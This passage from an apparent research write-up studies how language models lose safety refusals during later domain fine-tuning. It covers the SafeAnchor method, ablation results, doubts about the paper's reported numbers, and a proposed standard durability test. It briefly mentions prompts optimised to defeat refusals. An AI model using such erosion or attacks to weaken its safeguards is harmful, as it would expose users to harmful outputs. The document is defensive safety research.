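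Replay worked much better in Sheikh's experiments, which reused the solutions that had taught the model to reason. The safety examples here came from BeaverTails, a public dataset, rather than the private data Meta had used to train the chat model. Replaying the model's original refusals might protect them better. A company without the original data could collect refusals by sending harmful requests to the chat model before adapting it.

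### Restricting the updates

SafeAnchor tries to keep training on a new field away from the weight changes that affect safety most. It goes through the following steps for each field:

1. Measure how sensitive the model's answers are to small changes in the adapter's weights, using 500 examples of refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones.
2. In each layer, keep the most sensitive directions, enough to account for 90% of the total sensitivity. About eight directions per layer are enough.
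3. While training on the new field, remove all or part of each gradient that lies along those directions.
4. At the same time, penalize any change in the model's answers to the safety examples, measured by KL divergence.
5. After training, test the model on 200 harmful requests. If it refuses less than 95% as often as it originally did, train it for 200 steps on a mixture of safety data and data from the field.
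6. Find the sensitive directions again and merge them with the old ones before starting the next field.

If $g$ is the gradient and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the part of it that lies along the sensitive directions, training uses

$$\hat g = g - (1-\alpha)\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

Suppose the gradient is (3, 4) and only the second weight affects safety. With $\alpha = 0$, the update uses (3, 0) and doesn't change the second weight. With $\alpha = 0.25$, it uses (3, 1). The method sets $\alpha$ separately for each layer, with smaller values for more sensitive layers.

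Adding the parts one at a time shows which of them matter. The scores are from after medicine, law and code.

| Parts in use | Safety | Accuracy in the fields |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Full removal of $g_{\text{safe}}$ | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Partial removal | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Partial removal and penalty | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| All parts, including repair | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Restricting the gradient accounts for most of the benefit. Partial removal left the model safer than full removal did, even though it allows more movement in the directions that are supposed to matter for safety. The researchers don't explain this. This may be because the optimizer, AdamW, rescales the gradient separately for each weight. If a sensitive direction involves several weights, the rescaled step can point partly along it again, even after full removal.

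Finding the directions again after each field also helped, since safety was 5.1 points lower without this step. This fits Springer, Lee and colleagues' warning that protecting a fixed set of directions may not be enough. But the directions didn't change very much, and after three fields the new ones still had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with the originals.

The model also resisted deliberate attacks better. When harmful requests included text optimized to break its refusals, it refused 78.4% of them, compared with 49.3% for the model trained with 10% safety data and 31.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

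Some of the reported numbers don't fit together. Repair begins when the refusal rate falls below 86.8%, which is 95% of 91.4, and every repair brought the rate back above that level. Yet the average safety score after the code stage is 85.2. The two could differ because the safety score also includes truthfulness and bias, while the repair test counts only refusals. But the threshold is based on 91.4, the starting value of the combined score, so it's unclear which measure triggered the repairs. The repair test and the final test also each use 200 prompts from the same benchmark, and the paper doesn't say whether they are different prompts. If they overlap, the final score partly reflects repairs made in response to the same prompts.

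The added time is modest. Training on three fields took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, and a repair took five minutes. But the company that adapts the model has to do this work, and the original developer can't make it do so. Teaching safety earlier and training on reasons don't depend on the customer, because both are done before it receives the model.

Gan and colleagues propose a method that needs no retraining for models already adapted without these precautions. It uses a second, safer model to find a direction associated with safety and shifts the specialized model's internal states in that direction as it begins to answer. This improved results on safety benchmarks by up to 22.2% and preserved the model's specialized skill, but the second model has to run alongside the specialized one.

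### A standard test of durability

These methods would be easier to compare if developers tested safety after a fixed stage of later training. They would need to choose that stage in advance and describe it exactly, including the learning rate, any warmup, and whether they merged the old adapter first, since each of these changed the results in earlier experiments. The medical stage that Guo and colleagues used, with 5,000 questions and three epochs, is a reasonable example to follow.

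The test should cover several behaviors and report each one separately. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) examined whether AI agents could find ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to defeat safeguards. The public benchmarks it used for these failures would also work here. The test should also score refusals of blatant, borderline and harmless requests separately.

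A full test would have five parts:

1. Score the model on every behavior before safety training begins.
2. Save copies during safety training and record the step at which each behavior first reaches a fixed level.
3. Score the finished model, then run the standard later stage.
4. Test it often at first, for example after 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 steps, and then less often until the end.
5. Retrain the final copy on a small, fixed set of safety examples and count the steps each behavior needs to recover.

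The second part is the only unusual one, and the only one that would show whether a model loses quickly learned behaviors first. A company that starts with someone else's chat model can't do that part, but it can still do the last three.

Guo and colleagues report that SafeAnchor kept 93.2% of the original safety score. To calculate how much of the gain from safety training it kept, we also need the score from before that training. That score would be well above zero, because a model with no safety training would still give some truthful and unbiased answers. The next table assumes a score of 40 for illustration. The first three columns of figures cover medicine, law and code, and the last covers all five fields.

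| Method | Points lost | Share of score kept | Share of gain kept | Fields completed before falling below 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.8 | 48% | 7% | None |
| 10% safety data | 26.6 | 71% | 48% | One |
| SafeAnchor | 6.2 | 93% | 88% | At least five |

The ranking is the same on every measure, but ordinary fine-tuning seems to preserve half of the model's safety on one measure and almost none on another.

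Comparisons between two ways of teaching safety should start from equal scores and use several random seeds. Like any relearning test, the recovery test needs a control that never had safety training. Results should include both the number of steps and the level at which recovery stops, because a time limit alone would hide incomplete recovery. In SafeAnchor's repairs, 50 steps raised the score from 86.1 to 87.1 and 200 steps raised it to 88.9, but even 800 steps raised it only to 89.2, short of the original 91.4.

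The medical stage takes a little under two hours on two GPUs for a model with seven billion weights, so a developer could run the test on several candidate models before choosing one to release.
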